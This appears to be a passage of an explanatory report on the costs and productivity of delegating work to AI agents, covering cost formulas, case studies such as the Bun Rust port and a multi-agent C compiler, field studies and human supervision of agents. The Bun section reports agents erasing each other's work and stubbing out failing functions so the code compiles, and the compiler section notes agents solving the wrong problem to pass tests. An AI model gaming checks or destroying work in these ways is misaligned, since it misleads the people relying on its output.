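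Costs are also hard to predict. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use before starting a task, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. The time a person would need is also only a rough guide to cost. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour.

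A trial attempt makes a task's cost easier to predict. Smékal used results from four tasks to learn how cost changes with instructions and effort, then made one 11-cent attempt at the fifth. The cost predictions were typically off by 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A budget of 1.9 times the prediction covered the average cost in 90% of cases. For a recurring job, a firm can make similar predictions from its past bills.

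### Whether long tasks are getting cheaper

The price of completing a given task with an AI agent has fallen quickly, but the newest agents can also cost more to run on tasks that older ones couldn't do at all.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the time a human takes to do that task. If the task takes a human two hours and an attempt costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes.

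Ord analysed METR's chart of time horizon against spending for several agents. People's output rises almost in proportion to their pay, since eight hours of an engineer's time cost about eight times as much as one. Agents gain less from each extra dollar, and their curves eventually flatten. Ord called the point with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. The cost there ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

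The cost rises steeply near the end of the curve. By Ord's reading, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt therefore cost about $10 on the shorter task and $240 on the longer one, nearly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. GPT-5 cost as much as the engineer on two-hour tasks, but an agent that fails half the time would have to cost less than half as much as a person to be cheaper per success, even if checking were free.

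Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and where the curves flattened. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to lag increasingly behind METR's trend.

The evidence has large gaps, most of which he points out. The chart covers only a few models, and he compares cost with horizon, not with release date. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models also seem to be estimates based on an older model, so those agents may have been several times cheaper than estimated. All the models are now more than a year old.

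Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, so an agent that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. This is compatible with Ord's observation. Suppose this year's best agent has a one-hour horizon and costs $10 to run on a one-hour task. Next year's agent does the same task for $1, but has an eight-hour horizon and costs $400 to run on an eight-hour task. The one-hour task has become ten times cheaper, while the hourly cost at the horizon has risen from $10 to $50.

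Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that, from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They multiplied each model's token use by its prices, so the figures reflect the fact that newer models often write more. But most of the data comes from science and maths questions. SWE-bench Verified, the only coding test and the closest to agents' work, provided just 21 price points from 19 models.

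More recent estimates differ widely. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that the price per token of a given level of ability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimates differ partly because Epoch follows the cheapest route to each level of performance, including the choice of model and reasoning effort, while Zhu's index covers the whole market and counts only the price per token. Clients who always switch to the best offer should expect savings closer to Epoch's figure than clients who stay with the same model, since Zhu found that a model's price hardly changes after release.

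Zhu found no clear trend in the price of a completed task. Some estimates showed a rise and others a fall, and every uncertainty interval included zero. Zhu withdrew a result on this question from the paper's August version. The main problem was that the data contained only one measurement of each model's token use, made in summer 2026 and applied to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, so they can't refute that estimate.

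A firm that delegates the same kind of login repair every month should therefore expect the agent's bill to fall, especially if it changes models. The bill may not fall for a firm that always delegates the longest jobs the newest agent can manage. None of these price studies tracks the cost of a fixed set of tasks that take a person hours.

### The cost of a success when checking is free

Suppose an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and a free, perfect check shows whether it worked. If attempts are independent, someone who repeats the task until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts and pays c/p dollars on average. At $10 an attempt, a success costs an average of $20 if the success rate is 50% and $200 if it is 5%.

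The agent that costs least per attempt may therefore not cost least per success. *Claude Code*, a page on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives the accuracy and total cost of four models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. The accuracy percentages are consistent with 45 tasks, so dividing the totals gives the following approximate costs.

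| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 of 45 | $1.94 | $2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 of 45 | $1.52 | $2.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 45 | $1.46 | $3.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 of 45 | $7.37 | $17.46 |

Sonnet 4 cost the least per attempt, but not per success. Sonnet 4.5 cost five cents less per success than Opus 4.5, but left 17 tasks unsolved instead of ten. If a person has to do the unsolved tasks, the extra seven will cost far more than Sonnet 4.5 saves.

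Dividing the average cost by the average success rate assumes one attempt per task. If the client retries failed tasks, this can understate the cost per success when tasks differ in difficulty. The mixed agent described earlier succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% on the rest. At $10 an attempt, its 60% average gives a cost of $16.67 per success. But if the client retries every task until it succeeds, a success costs an average of $11.11 on the easy tasks and $33.33 on the hard ones, or $22.22 overall. The all-or-nothing agent always fails on some tasks, so the client needs a rule for when to stop retrying.

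Another attempt by the agent is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success times the cost of having a person do the task. If an attempt costs $10 and a person can do the task for $400, the chance of success only has to be above 2.5%. But the client must estimate that chance again after every failure, because each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task.

### The cost of unsolved problems

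Some of the best recent data on spending comes from a test where checking an answer is almost free and perfect. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each attempt ends after the agent has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

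Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, in 15 and 16 hours. The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. All the failed attempts ran out of budget. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. In total, it spent over $220,000 and solved five problems at least once.

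| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All others | 0 of 172 | none |

The total comes to over $44,000 per solved problem, but nearly all the money went on problems that Astra never solved. Later attempts were much less productive than the first run, since about $200,000 of extra spending solved only three more problems, at roughly $67,000 each. Neither average predicts the cost of a particular problem. Solving Problem 74 again would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most, but nobody knows whether any number of attempts by this agent would solve the problems it never solved.

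A spending limit also stops some attempts that would have succeeded. Both solutions to problem 1 and the only solutions to problems 548 and 571 cost more than $300. A limit of $1,500 would have allowed all of them, but each failed attempt could then have cost five times as much. Since the setups varied too, the results don't show how much the larger budgets helped.

Some of the problems Astra failed to solve were within AI's reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including Epoch's five. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

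The free check requires extra work from the agent, which must write the proof in a form a computer can verify. In an earlier case that Epoch describes, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A client can face the same tradeoff on ordinary work. Asking the agent to link every amount on a tax return to its source document raises c, but the time it saves the accountant may be worth more than the increase.

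The Erdős test also shows why a company's announcement of cheap solutions is a poor guide to what a client should expect to pay. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten open problems. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) takes this to mean $2,000 per problem, though OpenAI's wording suggests a total. Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without success. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on Epoch's test, calls such announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". If Epoch had published only its successful attempts, the highest cost reported would have been $1,384.

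### When a person has to check the result

Most professional work has no free check. Suppose that a person reviews the agent's result at a cost of r, always judges it correctly, and redoes the whole task if it is wrong. The expected cost is

c + r + (1 - p)H

The client always pays for the attempt and the review, and pays H again whenever the agent fails. Delegation is cheaper than doing the work oneself, which costs H, when

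c + r < pH

The right-hand side is the work the agent can be expected to save. When the agent's bill is negligible, a success rate of one half saves money only if the review takes less than half as long as the job.

Suppose a task, such as an afternoon's work on the login repair, costs $400 to do by hand. An agent's attempt costs $10, reviewing it costs $50, and the agent succeeds half the time.

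| Method | Agent | Review | Expected redoing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do it by hand | none | none | none | $400 |
| One attempt, 50% correct | $10 | $50 | $200 | $260 |
| Four attempts, selector raises this to 70% | $40 | $50 | $120 | $210 |
| Four attempts, selector raises this to 58% | $40 | $50 | $168 | $258 |
| One attempt, 50% correct, longer review | $10 | $200 | $200 | $410 |
| Four attempts, 70% correct, longer review | $40 | $200 | $120 | $360 |

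One attempt saves $140 on average. Making four attempts and using a selector to choose one saves another $50, if the selector is free and raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. In the experiments on choosing among finished attempts, the gain over a single attempt was at most about eight points. At eight points, the three extra attempts save only $2, and below 7.5 points they lose money. If an attempt cost $1 instead of $10, the extra attempts would break even at a gain of 0.75 points.

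With a $200 review, a single attempt costs $10 more on average than doing the work by hand. Even if the agent were free, delegation would only break even. A quicker review or a higher success rate would help much more. An automatic selector can therefore be useful, since raising the success rate to 70% turns the loss into a $40 saving.

The client can also send the task back to the agent after a failed review instead of redoing it by hand. A second attempt and review cost $60, so they are worthwhile if the chance of success after the first failure is above 15%. If attempts were independent, the client could keep sending the task back until a result passed, at an average cost of $120. But if the agent always fails on this kind of task, another attempt only adds $60. Whether to retry therefore depends on the agent. In Microsoft's Thinkingbox test, for example, a second attempt was much more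 promising with Kimi K3 than with GPT-6 Astra, most of whose failures were on tasks it never passed.

H, the cost of having a person do the work, depends on who that person is. At $120 an hour, a tax return costs $360 if an accountant new to the family takes three hours, but $80 if one who knows the family takes forty minutes. If an agent's attempt costs $10 and the review costs $50, delegation pays at success rates above 17% for the first accountant and above 75% for the second. The experienced accountant might also review the return faster, which would lower her threshold.

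### GDPval's version of the calculation

OpenAI's GDPval, the test in which experts compare agents' work with professionals', estimates costs in a similar way. It combines the agent's win rate with the cost of running the model, an expert's review and human rework. If rework means redoing the task from scratch, the calculation is the same as the one above. With p set to 83%, GPT-5.4's share of wins and ties, the $400 task would cost $128.

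That substitution may be too optimistic, because a winning report can still contain errors, or too pessimistic, because a losing one may be usable as it is or after ten minutes of editing. GDPval's experts could also compare the agent's version with a professional's, while a client who delegates the work usually has only the agent's. A firm should use the share of results it would accept, and separately count the time it spends repairing the rest.

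Delegation can cost much less when the agent's errors are easy to repair. If the only error in a tax return is a wrong wage figure, the accountant might correct it and rerun the tax engine for $20. Delegation would then cost $70 on average ($10 + $50 + $10) instead of $260. A flawed software design may not have a quick fix. If the agent has also damaged something while working, the failure can cost more than the original job.

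### Errors that the review misses

So far the reviewer has caught every error. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts a share b of wrong results, and that each one causes a loss of L. If the reviewer still accepts every correct result, the expected cost becomes

c + r + (1 - p)(1 - b)H + (1 - p)bL

The third term is the cost of redoing the failures that the reviewer catches, and the last is the expected loss from those the reviewer misses. In the $400 example with a $50 review, let b be 20% and L be $2,000, a little more than the family loses in the earlier tax example. The client spends $60 on the attempt and the review, $160 on redoing the work and $200 on missed errors. The total is $420, so delegation now costs more than the $400 the client would spend on doing the work by hand.

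The firm may not notice the problem, because its immediate cost has fallen from $260 to $220. A reviewer who misses errors sends less work back, so careless review appears to save money until the missed errors cause losses. If the client bears those losses, they may never appear in the firm's accounts.

A more careful review can be worth the money. If spending another $50 on the reviewer's time reduced the share of errors the reviewer misses from 20% to 5%, the total would fall from $420 to $350. Wrongly rejecting correct results also adds to the cost. If the reviewer rejects a tenth of them, redoing the work adds $20 on average.

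A fair comparison also has to include people's mistakes. If a person doing the job by hand makes the same $2,000 error 5% of the time, the real cost of manual work is $500. The cost of delegation with the $50 review also rises, from $420 to $460, because the person may make that error when redoing a task. Delegation is then $40 cheaper, but errors reach the client 12% of the time (10% from the agent and 2% from the person), compared with 5% for manual work. Some clients would not accept that higher error rate, however much delegation saved.

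The larger the possible loss, the more the savings from delegation depend on the reviewer. If the person makes no errors, as in the simpler case, and a missed agent error costs $20,000, delegating to an agent that is right half the time saves money only when the $50 review catches more than 98.5% of wrong results. If the agent is right 90% of the time, catching 85% is enough.

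## Reports and field studies of delegated work

The cost formulas depend on figures that a firm can get only from real work, such as how often it accepts an agent's result and how long checking takes. Some of these figures appear in published accounts of delegated work, which range from one founder's bookkeeping to data on more than 100,000 programmers. Many of these accounts come from companies that sell agents.

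People are more likely to report successes than failures. Suppose 200 people give an agent their accounts and 80 get a good result. If one in ten of those 80 writes about it, and only one in forty of the other 120 does, readers will find eight successes and three failures, which suggests a success rate of 73% instead of the actual 40%. People also rarely report how many attempts they discarded before the one they describe. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never disclose the failures.

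A case report can show that an agent is able to complete a task, but one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, even before allowing for unpublished failures.

### Tax returns at a network of accounting firms

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for accountants at Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. An accountant uploads a client's documents, the system extracts the figures and enters them in a tax engine, and the accountant reviews the draft. Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 season. OpenAI published these results with Thrive, and both companies gain from a good result because OpenAI sells Codex and Thrive owns and operates Crete.

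On average, it saved accountants about a third of their preparation time, which let them prepare about 50% more returns in the same time. They presumably spent the remaining time gathering papers and checking and correcting drafts.

In the most striking case, a senior accountant reportedly spent 15 hours on tax preparation this year, down from 180 the year before, a saving of 92%. Srinivasan and colleagues don't say how many returns she prepared in either year, or whether colleagues took over some of the work. They had data from more than 30 firms, so it isn't surprising that they found an exceptional case. A saving closer to a third is more likely at another firm, though that figure also comes without a comparison group.

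The accuracy claim, "up to 97%", is also a maximum. If it means the share of correct fields, a draft with 200 fields would still contain six errors. In the earlier example, a single wrong wage figure cost the family $1,653. The more useful measure is the share of returns with at least 75% of fields correct, which rose from a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks. A return that just reaches this threshold still needs corrections to 25% of its fields.

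Tax AI's accuracy score compares the draft with the return the accountant filed. If the accountant overlooks a misread W-2, the error appears in both and counts as correct. The developers also have to separate real mistakes from accountants' preferences, and they sometimes change the grader so that it stops counting preferences as failures. That is reasonable, but some of the rise to 86% may not reflect better drafts. But the system also took on harder returns as the season went on, which would have lowered its score.

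Accountants' corrections also help improve the system. For example, they may repeatedly have to fill in how many days a client rented out a property. The software collects these cases with their source documents and correct values, and Codex looks for the cause, changes the code and tests the result. Engineers then decide whether to release the change. Even so, the system took about six weeks and substantial supervision to reach 90% precision and recall on rental properties, meaning that 90% of the values it extracted were right and it found 90% of those it should have. A small accounting practice that buys a finished product has neither the engineers nor thousands of returns to learn from.

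Accountants remain involved in this work. In a customer story about HSP Gruppe, a network of tax advisers, OpenAI likewise says that the professional still reviews the work and has final responsibility for it.

### A small partnership's books

*Claude is my accountant now* is a first-hand account by Moriarity, who does not sell agents. He and a partner own a software business with about $20,000 in annual revenue. Every year he spends a few hours preparing statements for his accountant, who is also his father. In January 2026 he tried to have Claude prepare them.

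The first try failed. Moriarity wrote a bookkeeping tool for the agent, but it was unreliable and Claude eventually stopped using it. By then the experiment had taken far longer than doing the books by hand.

He then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the year's bank and payment records and a short description of the business. The agent asked who owned the business, how to treat payments to the partners and what the opening balances were. Later it asked about an unexplained $300 expense. In just under six minutes, it produced an income statement, a balance sheet, two other reports and notes on its decisions.

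Moriarity checked that the closing cash balance of $2,728.70 matched his accounts. That check would reveal a missing transaction but not one recorded in the wrong category, such as the laptop entered as rent in the earlier example.

The balance can also match when income is recorded in the wrong year. Moriarity had told the agent to use accrual accounting, which records income and expenses in the period they belong to, regardless of when the money moves. If a customer pays in December for a year's subscription, most of that income belongs to the next year. But the opening cash plus the reported profit, minus the payments to the partners, equals the closing cash to the cent, so the agent seems to have made no adjustments for timing. There may have been none to make, but the cash balance can't show whether any were needed. Moriarity's father would still prepare the return itself.

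### Rewriting Bun in another language

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he supervised the work alone and merged the result after 11 days. He mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

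Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to expressing Zig patterns in Rust. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out tasks to many agents in a loop. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the project. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning. One of them noticed that some new code would free the same memory twice, although it compiled without errors.

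The project had several false starts. Within minutes of the start of the first full run, agents were using commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Each time, he changed the workflow instead of repairing the code by hand. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, writing the code took about two days, and most of the other nine days went to making it compile and pass its tests.

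Those tests were the main check. They are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun is written in, and on Linux they make almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port only after it had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port but not after it), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true, but the Rust assertion that the agents used drops that code from the release build. The code inside one assertion updated the list of files that Bun's development server reloads, so reloading broke for some projects in the released program but worked in the developers'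 own builds.

The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. At 2,000 hours each and the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer, that comes to $720,000, more than four times as much. But Sumner also says the team would never have spent that year and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. The tokens and Sumner's time were therefore an added expense, and the $555,000 difference was not a saving.

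Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already used the port.

devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* quotes Sumner in May as seeing a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", when the port already passed 99.8% of the tests. The larger line count in the title probably refers to the new code. If Sumner had thrown the port away, he might never have published the cost or the false starts.

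### A compiler built by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar project from February 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

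No agent directed the others. Each worked in its own copy of the project and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback the agents received, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the tests.

This arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was a single pass-or-fail test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

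Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, and switching some of them back to GCC narrowed it down. This let different agents look for different bugs. Afterwards they still had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

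The compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but it isn't a full replacement for GCC. It needs GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of building a program are still unreliable. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with its optimisations turned off. New features and repairs often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but couldn't.

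Carlini considers the code reasonable but well below an expert's standard. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed it and was generally impressed. Unusually, Carlini also reports that earlier Claude 4 models failed at the same project. None of them produced a compiler that could handle large programs.

### Dividing a job and repeating it

Sumner's 64 agents together made one attempt at the port, because each agent did a part and the unfinished work carried over. Carlini's 16 agents likewise made one attempt at a compiler. Neither project shows how often a second attempt would succeed.

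Dividing a job and repeating it have opposite effects on the chance of success. If 64 agents each attempt the whole job independently, and each has a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 96% of the time, although someone still has to recognise which. If the job is instead split into 64 parts, one for each agent, and each agent gets its part right 95% of the time, all the parts will be right only 4% of the time.

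A divided job therefore needs a check on each part and a way to repair it. If the check finds every faulty part and a second try also succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all 64 parts are right rises from 4% to 85%. A third try raises it to 99%. Both projects worked roughly like this, with tests that could be rerun after every repair. Dividing a job is also much cheaper than repeating it, since 64 attempts cost 64 times as much as one, while 64 parts cost as much as a single job plus coordination.

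However, dividing a task among agents doesn't provide a second opinion. If one agent reads the W-2s and four others handle the rest of the tax return, only one agent reads a badly scanned W-2. If all five drafted the whole return separately, their readings could be compared.

These two jobs were also unusually easy to check. The old version of Bun defined how the new one should behave, and GCC did much the same for the compiler, so the agents hardly had to decide what would count as a good result.

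### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work where that decision is most of the job. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the persona a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model use and access to specialised processors. A researcher from each original team then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

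Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless found that the agents had done all the engineering. The agents had surveyed the literature, fixed faulty machines, run hundreds of experiments and written complete papers. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own.

The agents handled those ideas badly. They tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for weaker ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its direction after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewer had never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. They responded to its criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both papers also exceeded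 the conference's page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them unread.

The results suggest that agents are much worse at responding to a reviewer who finds the experiments unconvincing than at fixing a failing test in Bun. The test shows which behaviour to fix, but after such a review the agent has to work out what would convince the reviewer, and may have to abandon days of work. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail at this.

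Kirgis and colleagues name several possible biases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions their own way. The study's core team includes researchers known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have led them to write up negative results. But whether a paper broke the page limit isn't a matter of opinion, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones.

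Unlike most case reports, this one discloses every run, including two weaker pilot runs and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness. The repeat had most of the same problems, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

### What developers produce after adopting agents

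Field data cover ordinary users as well as the most successful ones. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026 about 70% of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour. The estimate counts these requests whether or not the agent completed them.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output instead. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when developers were much less likely to be using AI already. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

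| Measure of output | After adoption, relative to before |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, output is

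Y = (½A^(-3) + ½H^(-3))^(-1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21% and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would not add more than 26%.

The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Agents may write longer code and save their changes more often than people do, so the first rows of the table probably overstate how much more work gets done. The number of releases may understate the increase if each release now contains more. Developers also choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as a busy project begins. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on tools without AI, but these checks can't rule out the problem the way random assignment would.

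The study also covers four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or good ones take longer to find users. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where a tool with ten users may be worth a lot.

### Time saved according to transcripts

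METR estimated time savings from 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the session's successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for some staff members to about 13 for one.

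METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. Nobody would have done some of the tasks by hand, and in a sample of eight pieces of work from one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. The model also assessed each session separately, so it could miss when someone started a new session because the previous one had failed. For 34 sessions, METR's staff also estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and were usually higher.

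METR may also have underestimated the time people spent, because it counted only ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would add nothing to the total, so much of the time spent on careful review may be missing.

The person with the highest estimated saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Parallel work may explain part of the larger saving, but it may also have added tasks of little value.

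When agents speed up only part of a job, the whole job speeds up by less. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, or 2.5 times the normal amount.

### Why single cases look better than averages

The largest individual gains are similar. The accountant's hours fell by a factor of 12, and one METR employee's estimated gain was a factor of 13. The averages are also close, at 1.5 times the throughput for Crete's accountants and 1.3 times the releases for GitHub's developers. These numbers measure different things, so the similarities may be a coincidence, but the largest gains are far above the averages in both fields.

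Selective reporting and the choice of project probably explain part of the difference. Sumner and Carlini each picked a project with excellent tests and spent much of their time improving the process, while the GitHub data include every kind of project and many less experienced users. Timing also matters, because the GitHub data go back to 2022 and include autocomplete, whereas Sumner had a model that wasn't yet public.

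Much of the disagreement is also about what to count. Case reports usually give the time saved on the part of the job that the agent did, while field data on releases measure the final output. Both can be right. For example, if writing code takes up a quarter of a developer's week and an agent makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 77.5% of the original time, so output rises by only 29%.

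Randomized experiments avoid selective reporting, but their results soon go out of date. Demirer and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. METR, which ran it, now thinks its design may understate the benefit, because the developers worked on one task at a time and couldn't run several agents in parallel. Such experiments are also becoming more expensive, since participants give up more by working without AI than they used to.

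## How people review delegated work and answer for it

GitHub's developers produced far more code but did not release much more software, because human stages such as review limited how much they could release. Most people set the direction for a long task and check the agent's result, and few watch it throughout. At one company with more than two years of data, people reviewed a smaller share of the work as its volume grew. Reviewers also miss many errors when nothing draws attention to them. Under US law, the taxpayer and the paid preparer are still responsible for a tax return that an agent drafted.

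### Supervision while the agent works

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to judge who made each important decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. For the login repair, a developer might decide that the website and the mobile app should keep sharing one piece of code, and let the agent write it.

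An average prompt led to about ten actions by the agent. Prompts from users who seemed expert in the task led to 12, and those from novices to about five. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Anthropic compared sessions that involved similar work and had similar estimated value. But models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

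Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to Latent Space. The forum post *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest turns nearly doubled within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than half.

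Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text. Anthropic thinks experienced users change strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when they see a problem. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who use a tool for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

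Longer tasks seem to need more steering. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, since an intervention can be anything from a rescue to a small clarification. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, so a researcher who spent the whole day watching one agent at a time would see less than a third of that work.

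Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers have given them less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) bases its main results on 86 of 306 survey responses, those that described systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep the agents controllable. The responses date from 2025 and came largely through the researchers' own networks, so they are weak evidence of how long such agents run now.

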